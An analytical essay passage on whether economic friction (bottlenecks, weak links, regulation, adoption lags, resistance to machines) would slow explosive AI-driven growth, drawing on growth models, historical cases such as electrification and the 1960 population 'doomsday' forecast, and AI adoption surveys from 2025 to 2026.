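With friction, technology no longer becomes infinite but levels off at 10, where the two terms cancel. It still reaches 5 in about year 102 and 9 in about year 133. Without friction it would have reached 5 in year 80, so friction delays a fivefold improvement by about 22 years. Growth rises from 0.9% a year at the start to 2.5% a year when technology reaches 5, and only then starts to slow. Someone alive in year 100 would be living through the fastest growth in history and might see no sign of the ceiling.

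Some resistive terms don't remove the infinity. If the resistance is proportional to x, so that dx/dt = x² − 0.5x, x still becomes infinite at about t = 1.39. Benford's claim holds only if resistance eventually grows faster than the feedback it opposes, and he gave no reason to expect that glitches and power failures would create such resistance.

Friction might also weaken the feedback by lowering the exponent. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but a distant one if the exponent is only slightly higher. The singularity comes at t = 10 with an exponent of 1.1 and at t = 100 with 1.01. He also found equations that never reach infinity but grow extremely fast, including one that starts at 1 and passes 190 million by t = 3. We therefore can't infer much about how fast a curve rises from whether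 it ever becomes infinite.

Nielsen doubted that the resistance would last. He thought a superintelligence might find ways around it, and that even a real interruption might be temporary, and the rest of humanity could then follow. He thought Benford's main point needed more evidence, but credited him with distinguishing how long a transition takes for an individual from how long it takes for a large group, since the two can differ widely.

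### Bottlenecks

Economists seldom subtract a resistive term. They usually model friction as a bottleneck, in which machines speed up some tasks and the remaining tasks hold back the total. A common way to write this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a·M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, a is the share of tasks that machines do, M is how much they get done, H is how much people get done on the other tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Everything except a and σ starts at 1. Suppose that machines do 95% of tasks and become 100 times more productive, while people stay as they are. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and

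Y = 1 / (0.95/100 + 0.05) ≈ 16.8.

Better machines can shrink the first term to almost nothing but can't reduce the second, so output can never rise more than 20-fold. A hospital with instant, free diagnosis still needs someone to turn patients in bed. If σ is 2, the same machines raise output about 91-fold, and further improvements can raise it without limit, because people can use more of what has become plentiful in place of what is still scarce.

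| Share of tasks people still do | Output at elasticity 0.5, machines 100 times better | Ceiling at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2, machines 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 | 30 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 67 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 | 91 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 98 |
| 0% | 100 | None | 100 |

At the lower elasticity, most of the gain in output comes when machines take over the last tasks. If machines take over one percentage point of tasks each year, output grows by 2% in the year their share rises from 50% to 51%, and by 50% in the year it rises from 98% to 99%. An economy heading for an explosion could therefore grow at an ordinary rate when machines do half the work, so slow growth at that stage is poor evidence that friction will prevent the explosion.

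The calculation also assumes that workers who lose their tasks do nothing else. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead assumes that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. If machines do 95% of tasks without limit, each remaining task gets 20 times as much labour, and the ceiling rises from 20-fold to 400-fold. How easily workers can change jobs, for example from programming to nursing, may therefore matter as much as how good the machines are.

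### When machines can do every task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built an influential model that treats AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation. Its main lesson, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarize it, is that automating research with AI could raise growth or even cause a singularity, but growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete. The limit comes from the Baumol effect, in which tasks that are essential but hard to improve take up a growing share of the economy and hold it back.

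The case for explosive growth starts from the possibility that no such tasks remain. An economy can now use its profits to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do all the work, the economy could build both. More output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output and ideas. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson argued that this could restore the accelerating growth that the world had before birth rates fell. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

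Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much friction it would take to stop this feedback. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, which excludes recoveries from a crash. In their model, doubling every physical input multiplies output by 2^β, and the extra research that higher output pays for adds a further gain. Using an estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. Scarce land or energy would therefore stop the acceleration only if doubling all the machines, factories and AI workers raised output by less than 60%.

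Cheap AI workers might be enough for rapid growth even without new ideas. In a second model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an economy that saves a fifth of its income can buy the equivalent of one human worker for $15,000. The paper derives that price from the cost of computer chips and a best guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the price becomes $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its income. The guess is a fragile basis for a forecast, but an error in it would mainly affect the date. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold underestimate would delay the growth by a little over eight years.

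The limits in these models are high. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on about 100 times as much land. Output growing by 30% a year would take about 17.5 years to rise 100-fold. As with the resistive term, growth can be very fast even if a real limit eventually stops it.

They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They also warn against confidence in that figure, because the models describe an economy unlike any that economists have measured. Another simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives a lower peak growth rate. As *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarizes it, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year and cuts wages by about 85%. Wages collapse because scarce labour no longer limits production.

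### How slowly weak links give way

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find much slower growth from a similar starting point. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links" and use an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, unlimited productivity on 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs. They also calculate that if machines did half of all paid human work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth.

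In their full model, workers can move to the remaining tasks, and machines can automate research as well as production. They run it with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

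The model also shows that near-term growth would be a poor guide to long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is zero, growth explodes. If it is 3%, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. With the first set of numbers, the two growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

One number, Φ, decides whether growth runs away in the intermediate case, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Φ works like the exponent in Moravec's equation: above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula,

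Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where x is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. For American business as a whole, x is 1.7% and Φ comes out just below 1. For the computer industry, x is 4% and Φ is about 2. Small changes matter near the boundary. With x at 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. If machines were taking over tasks only half as fast, Φ would be below 0.6.

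Growth can become high even below the boundary. At the more exact value for American business, 0.95, it would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

The value of x comes from an unusual measurement, which the economists themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. Their results are also preliminary. The February 2026 abstract of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* reported that machine productivity had outpaced the rest of productivity growth by at least 5 percentage points a year. By the end of March, the reported gap between machines and labour was at least 3 percentage points.

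Some readers think the exercise is too cautious. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the timing. It argues that automation will come earlier than Charles Jones allows for, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, which it compares with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Both sides could accept the same production function and still disagree this much, because the function doesn't specify when machines will learn each task.

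### Delays in building and investing

Bottlenecks limit what an economy can produce with the machines it has. Kelly and More objected mostly that it takes time to build things and persuade people to pay for them. The research institute Epoch AI included some of these delays in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run with their own assumptions.

In the simulation, investment buys chips and research, which together determine how much computing power is available to train and run AI. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output is reinvested. The simulation represents friction by making it more expensive to build quickly, so doubling the stock of chips in one year costs much more than doubling it over five. Users can also set limits on energy and heat, make tasks poor substitutes for one another, or add a resource such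 as land that nobody can produce.

These frictions don't slow growth much in the default results. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted a projection of 23% growth in world output in 2027, which its hosts found hard to believe. Epoch AI later added to the model investors who are unsure whether AI will work, companies that don't capture all the benefits of their research, and obstacles to workers changing jobs. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks and becomes explosive near full automation.

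That result is less reassuring about friction than it sounds, because the simulation leaves out the kinds that critics stress most. *On not feeling the AGI* criticizes the simulation for ignoring regulatory, legal and social friction, and *GATE* acknowledges that rules could keep AI out of some occupations. The simulation also has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so no budget committees, rival companies or voters can object. It lets AI without a body replace people in every task, though Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says that in practice AI would need extra equipment such as robots, and that some of the predictions are unrealistic as a result. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, called its assumptions about the cost of rapid building controversial but valued having something definite to argue about.

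Other omissions lower the growth that *GATE* predicts. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, partly because including it would often produce runaway growth that the method can't handle. The absence of an infinity in its results is therefore not evidence against one. *GATE* is also not independent support for Erdil and Besiroglu, who were both at Epoch AI when they wrote their paper.

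### Ramani and Wang's objections

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, collected the frictions that such models omit. Their technical arguments have dated more than their economic ones. For example, in 2023 they thought it telling that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and its successors.

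They begin with bottlenecks, using an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, they suggest, the economy might only double in size. The first row of the table above gives almost the same result. They conclude that the obstacles are stronger in combination, because AI has to overcome all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that many such objections aren't quantified. They also point out that several depend on the same elasticity, so if one fails, others are likely to fail too. Multiplying the separate chances of each objection failing would therefore overstate how much protection they give together.

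Ramani and Wang then argue that societies often refuse technology they already have. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although equipment that could partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and health care, which are heavily regulated and involve physical work, make up over a third of the American economy. AI can also create friction. Ramani and Wang quote the writer Callum Williams, who says that a resident who opposes a new building can use GPT-4 to produce a well-written 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and someone then has to answer it.

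Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because it would have to hold almost everywhere for decades despite enormous rewards for breaking it. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which treaties have restrained only imperfectly, rather than with nuclear power, which governments have often held back. They also mention that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans.

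That reply concerns whether restrictions would last, but if they did, they could be very effective. Suppose that every country kept AI out of a third of the economy and that σ were 0.5. If nobody changed jobs, output could rise at most threefold, which over 20 years is less than 6% a year. But a single country could escape the limit by lifting its restrictions, so the argument depends more on politics than on production.

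Ramani and Wang also expect people to pay a "human premium" for things they value because other people do them. Much of teaching is motivating students, for example, and much of art's value comes from its social context. As machines made everything else cheap, such work would take up more of people's spending and hold back growth. But even if this preference never faded and such work made up 5% of tasks, output in the bottleneck model could still rise 20-fold, which is more than 11 years of growth at 30% a year.

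Ramani and Wang also cite a 2023 finding by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish that real interest rates over 10, 30 and 50 years were low. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. The low rates are good evidence about what investors believed at the time, but weaker evidence about AI, because investors can be wrong and may have changed their minds since.

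Ramani and Wang had most often heard the reply that AI would soon automate AI research and then solve the other problems itself. They answer that automating research faces the same hurdles, and that even a very intelligent machine would not be enough to automate all of research and development. This answer is convincing for research that depends on laboratory work and unwritten knowledge, but less so for research that consists mostly of writing and testing programs.

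### How well anyone has measured the deciding numbers

The elasticity of substitution affects these results more than any other number that economists have tried to measure. Their many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour disagree. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review's estimate of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on another review, which finds between 0.45 and 0.87 for the United States. If machines do 95% of tasks and become 100 times better at them, output rises 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, 11-fold at 0.45 and 72-fold at 0.87.

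The models also need the elasticity between tasks, which those studies did not quite measure. When capital becomes cheap, companies both use more of it and hand more tasks over to it. Jones and Tonetti argue that the published figures include both responses, so the elasticity between tasks must be lower. If they are right, the low end of the range is the better guide.

In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. The key question for him was how easily information could replace conventional inputs. If it replaces them easily, computing should take a growing share of income as it gets cheaper, and growth should speed up. He tested for several such signs and concluded that a singularity was not near.

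Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips have become vastly more powerful. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall, because computers got cheaper faster than people found new uses for them. But nearly all those computers needed a person to operate them. A machine that can do the person's job may replace labour much more easily, and we can't tell from the old figures whether it will.

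The share of tasks that machines will never do is harder still to estimate. The bottleneck model gives a ceiling of 20-fold if the share is 5% and 100-fold if it is 1%, and no existing data distinguish the two. Simulations can show how wide the uncertainty is but can't reduce it. RAND, a research organization, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. On average, growth was 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the second. RAND treats this as an upper bound because the estimate assumes that the AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully. The figure is far below explosive growth, and it comes from a method that economists on both sides would recognize.

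### What growth models leave out

Growth models describe only output as statisticians record it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether official figures might miss an explosion, for example because agencies are slow to count new products. They think this is unlikely, and cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. That estimate is more reassuring about products that resemble today's than about products that nobody knows how to price.

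None of the models has a variable for what people understand, so two economies with the same output would look identical even if engineers could explain the machines in only one of them.

A bottleneck model can still include understanding as a task. Suppose that the last 5% of tasks consist of people checking what machines propose and approving only what they can follow. With an elasticity of 0.5 and machines 100 times better at everything else, the checkers would limit output to 16.8 times its old level. They would be very well paid, receiving 84% of all income, so every company would have a strong reason to find a way to do without them.

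This kind of friction would protect understanding as long as the rules required it, but the reward for abolishing the rules would grow as the machines improved. Jones (2026) also points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to output and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

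## What earlier technologies and growth spurts show

One forecast of a singularity has already reached its date. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and many readers took the article as a joke. But the formula was fitted to historical data, and during the 1960s and 1970s it did better than conventional projections, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

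### The population forecast for 2026

Fruit flies in a jar multiply until crowding stops them. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might do the opposite. Because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive, so its growth rate would rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years and got

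N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the runaway curve dx/dt = x² again. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains: 33 years from 1960, then 17 years, then 8. The margin of error on the final date was five and a half years either way.

| Year | Formula, at mid-year | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
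| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026) that the population fell behind the forecast around 1993.

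Demographers had objected from the start. One objection, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats, was that the population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true, but the doubling time in the formula didn't fall to nine months until about May 2025, when the formula gave a population of 120 billion. The objection therefore ruled out only the last 18 months of the 66-year forecast.

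Falling birth rates broke the trend much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster had described the trend correctly just as it was ending. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population had grown because more children survived, not because families were having more of them (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). By the early 2000s it was roughly 1.2%, while the formula required nearly 4%. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives 0.8% for the year to October 2025.

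The growth rate had therefore started to fall within three years of the article, but the population stayed above the forecast curve for another 30 years. Anyone who checked the forecast against the number of people alive would have thought it was holding until the 1990s.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. The model holds income per person at subsistence level, so every gain in output becomes a gain in population, and it produces the same kind of infinity as von Foerster's formula. The link from output to population failed because once people had more than they needed to live, they stopped using the surplus to have more children.

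Population growth slowed because people used their wealth differently, not because they ran out of food or land or because an institution held the process back, so this was not friction in the critics' sense. In *1960*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) argued that the slowdown also cancelled an economic singularity, because fewer people meant fewer researchers, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Davidson's case for explosive growth relies on the same step, which falling birth rates cannot block.

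Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He found that it fits only from about 1700 to 2000 and would have reached infinity in 2030, very close to the original date. His replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. That symmetry comes from the function he chose, and little else supports it. The United Nations count had already passed his predicted peak in October 2025, at 8.25 billion, though the World Bank series he used runs slightly lower.

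Others expect world population to peak much later. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. Although growth is already clearly slowing, forecasters differ by half a century about when it will end.

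### Electric motors in factories

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came late. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, uses this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and half only around 1920.

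A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had little reason to scrap it. Hanson similarly argued in 1998 that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would change little at first, because most of what consumers pay for is getting the electricity to them.

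The productivity of American manufacturing, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors accounted statistically for about half of this acceleration. Friction had held the gains back for decades, and then many of them arrived within ten years. A critic in 1905 could have cited good figures to argue that electricity had disappointed industry.

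Engineers understood the electric motor well before 1900, but people needed much longer to work out how to organize a factory around it. They learned by building factories and seeing what happened, which was slow but involved nothing too hard for people to understand. The case therefore supports the critics on both speed and comprehension, though on comprehension it is evidence only about machines that people designed.

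### Railways that did not fit together

From the 1830s, railways in the southern United States mostly laid their rails 5 feet apart. Much of the rest of the country came to use 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two met, workers had to unload the freight or change the wheels under the wagons. The southern companies finally agreed to convert, and on 31 May and 1 June 1886 their crews moved one rail 3 inches inwards along some 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was near enough to the northern one for the same trains to run on both.

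The conversion ended half a century of incompatibility within two days. In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020), the economist Daniel Gross found that a large share of freight on the routes he examined moved from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices did not change. The southern railways belonged to a cartel that fixed their rates, and Gross argues that the cartel probably both made the conversion possible and kept customers from benefiting much from it.

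In Australia, incompatibility lasted longer. After the railways of New South Wales and Victoria met at Albury in 1883, passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains there until 1962, because the two colonies had chosen different gauges. Australian engineers knew how to move a rail, but they had to deal with two governments and, in Victoria, a network of wide-gauge trains. Delays like this depend mostly on who has to agree and who pays, so better engineering does little to shorten them. Converting software involves no physical work on track, but it can require the same kind of agreement.

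### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In late August 1830, farm labourers in east Kent began to break the threshing machines that were replacing their main winter work, beating grain from the stalks by hand. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, often accompanied by threatening letters signed with the made-up name "Captain Swing". Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), counted 387 threshing machines destroyed. Courts tried nearly 2,000 people, of whom 19 were hanged and more than 450 were transported to the Australian colonies.

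The labourers lost in court but succeeded for a time in limiting the use of threshing machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that the machines did not come back on the old scale, and they judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farm equipment to locate the machines and confirmed that there was more unrest in the parishes that had them.

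The Luddites, who broke textile machinery from 1811, were much less successful. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts, and the textile industry kept mechanizing. One likely reason for the difference is that farm labour was cheap, so a farmer lost little by giving up his threshing machine, and many farmers had no great wish to defend theirs. A mill owner had to compete with others who used machines. Steam-powered threshing became common in England later in the century, so even the successful resistance delayed mechanization by only a few decades.

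Resistance is unlikely to stop a very profitable technology. Labourers could delay threshing machines because the machines were only slightly better at threshing than the labourers were.

### Measured adoption lags

Single cases can mislead, because historians choose the ones with good stories. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates adoption delays more broadly, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average adoption lag, from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country, was 45 years. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

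Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies after shorter lags than older ones. Some of this decline may come from the method, because their data stop in the early 2000s, and a 45-year lag for a technology invented in 1985 would not appear in them. Some countries had not yet adopted the newest technologies, so the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. The decline appears over such a long period that the method probably doesn't explain all of it, but I would not assume the trend will continue for new inventions.

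That last figure also measures only when a technology arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri looked separately at how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. The earlier model of leaders and followers produced a similar pattern.

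The average may understate friction because the sample excludes inventions that friction stopped completely. All 15 technologies became important enough for governments and companies to keep statistics on them across many countries.

### Growth that sped up anyway

World growth accelerated over the same period. In his 1998 essay on investment, Hanson put the combined growth of population and consumption per person at about 0.4% a year in 1750, 1.3% in 1825, 2.2% in 1905 and 3.4% in 1995. The growth rate rose more than eightfold, even though the figures include the effects of the incompatible gauges, the riots and the slow electrification.

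Hanson looked much further back in another 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry). Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 909 years under farming. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he put the doubling time under industry at about 15 years. The move to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster again. If another transition sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

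He also noticed that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next one began. That is about eight doublings, or 120 years at the industrial pace. He therefore thought a new mode might appear within the next century, though he called the evidence for this weak.

A three-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with a 45-year adoption lag. Even a five-year lag would be far too long, since the economy would double 20 times in that period and become about a million times larger. Hanson was aware of this problem and wrote in his essay on investment that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, so no single technology was likely to produce fast growth quickly.

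A new way of producing things can take over without everyone adopting it. Ancient DNA indicates that farming spread through most of Europe largely because farmers moved in and had more children, while the hunters they met contributed much less to the later population. A fast-growing part of the economy could take over in a similar way. If it started at 0.1% of the world economy and doubled every year while the rest grew at 3%, it would overtake the rest in just over ten years, even if nobody outside it changed anything. Friction in the old economy would then matter only as far as the new part had to buy from it, sell to it or obey its laws, though at 0.1% of the total it would presumably have to do all three.

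### One curve, three curves or an S

The estimates behind these eras are poor. Hanson used figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had no direct measurements of output for most of the period and inferred it from population estimates and assumptions about income. The 1750 figure in Hanson's table of growth rates draws on two countries, and he warned that it was very crude. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that population estimates for the ancient world are too unreliable to show whether growth was accelerating steadily before modern times. He thinks the solid evidence is for one large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution.

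The historical data are loose enough that very different curves fit them. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a single hyperbola to world output until about 1955, when growth became slower than the curve, and finds no trace of the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko finds that population growth abruptly became four times as fast around 1693, and credits the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Output and population move together for most of history, so it's odd that the Industrial Revolution would have such a large effect on population growth and none on output growth. The 2015 paper is a preprint, and straight lines drawn through the reciprocals of output are weak support for its claim that industry changed nothing.

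The date at which growth would become infinite is also hard to extract from the data. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The three fits gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to von Foerster's. Yakovenko thinks data from after 2000 favour 2030, but by then the population was already departing from the curve.

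The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that the whole record is part of an S-curve. On such a curve, the growth rate falls as the quantity x approaches a ceiling K:

growth rate = r(1 − x/K)

An S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate and is indistinguishable from an exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen to 50%. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected lists of major turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and used the shrinking gaps between them to measure change. Both an exponential and an S-curve fit the data, but he preferred the S-curve, which implied that change was already at its fastest and would slow from then on. Kurzweil used the same milestones in 2005 as evidence of acceleration.

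Modis is right that single technologies usually follow an S-curve as they saturate their market. I find his milestones much less convincing, since any list of great events depends on who makes it, and people remember recent events in more detail than old ones. Population has grown roughly as he would expect, but one S-curve can follow another. According to Nautilus, Birchenall calculated that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since farming began would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Growth fell well short of that for many centuries, then took off. A forecaster who had seen only the slow centuries might reasonably have concluded that population had leveled off for good.

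### What two transitions can support

Hanson's record contains two accelerations in growth, of about 250-fold and 60-fold, with a geometric mean of about 120. The usual formula for predicting a third value from two, applied to the logarithms, gives an even chance that the next factor falls between about 36 and 420, which corresponds to a doubling time between two weeks and five months. But the 95% prediction range runs from 120 divided by about 6.6 million to 120 multiplied by the same number, so it includes growth almost stopping.

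The calculation also generously assumes that the two factors are exact, that the causes of farming and industry have something in common with the cause of the next transition, and that there will be a next transition. If Garfinkel is right that only the industrial acceleration is well documented, there is only one value, and no formula can produce a range from it.

Growth has accelerated before despite long delays, so such delays don't rule out another acceleration. Nor can past accelerations be used to predict when the next one will come. History offers even less evidence on whether the singularity would be beyond human comprehension. Humans worked out how to farm and how to build steam engines, and a hunter's child could learn to farm just as a farmer's child could learn to tend an engine. Neither transition involved a technology that a nonhuman mind had designed.

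## How fast AI has spread since 2025

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people alive if each user is a different person. ChatGPT was less than four years old, while the technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data took 45 years on average just to arrive in a country. American employers have adopted AI more slowly. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of Census Bureau figures, shows that the share using AI rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

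### Counting the users

The Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker whose bookkeeper drafted letters with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. It then began asking about "any of its business functions". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the answers of firms with at least 250 employees. About 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025. About 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026, and 40.7% by October. The new wording probably caused most of the first jump, but the question did not change during the later rise.

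Short-term changes in the survey results can also mislead. Late in 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that adoption was flattening, because the share of Americans using AI at work, estimated from the old question, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Over the following year, adoption as measured by the broader question rose by more than seven points.

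In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first survey with the new name, the share of employers who didn't know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share who said yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. But among employers who gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the drop is poor evidence that adoption has stalled.

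Other sources give much higher figures, mostly because they measure something different. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the share, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found with Census data. Workers can also use chatbots that their employers never bought. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared employers' answers with a survey of individuals, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) adds individuals' use of AI outside work.

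Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) relies on records of business spending. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and its customers may be more interested in new technology than most businesses. Still, payments show that a business thought AI was worth buying. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI above half by September 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes the survey behind the highest figure in the table, which covered about 6,000 executives in four countries.

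| Group | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American employers | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American employers with at least 250 staff | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| American employers, weighted by staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
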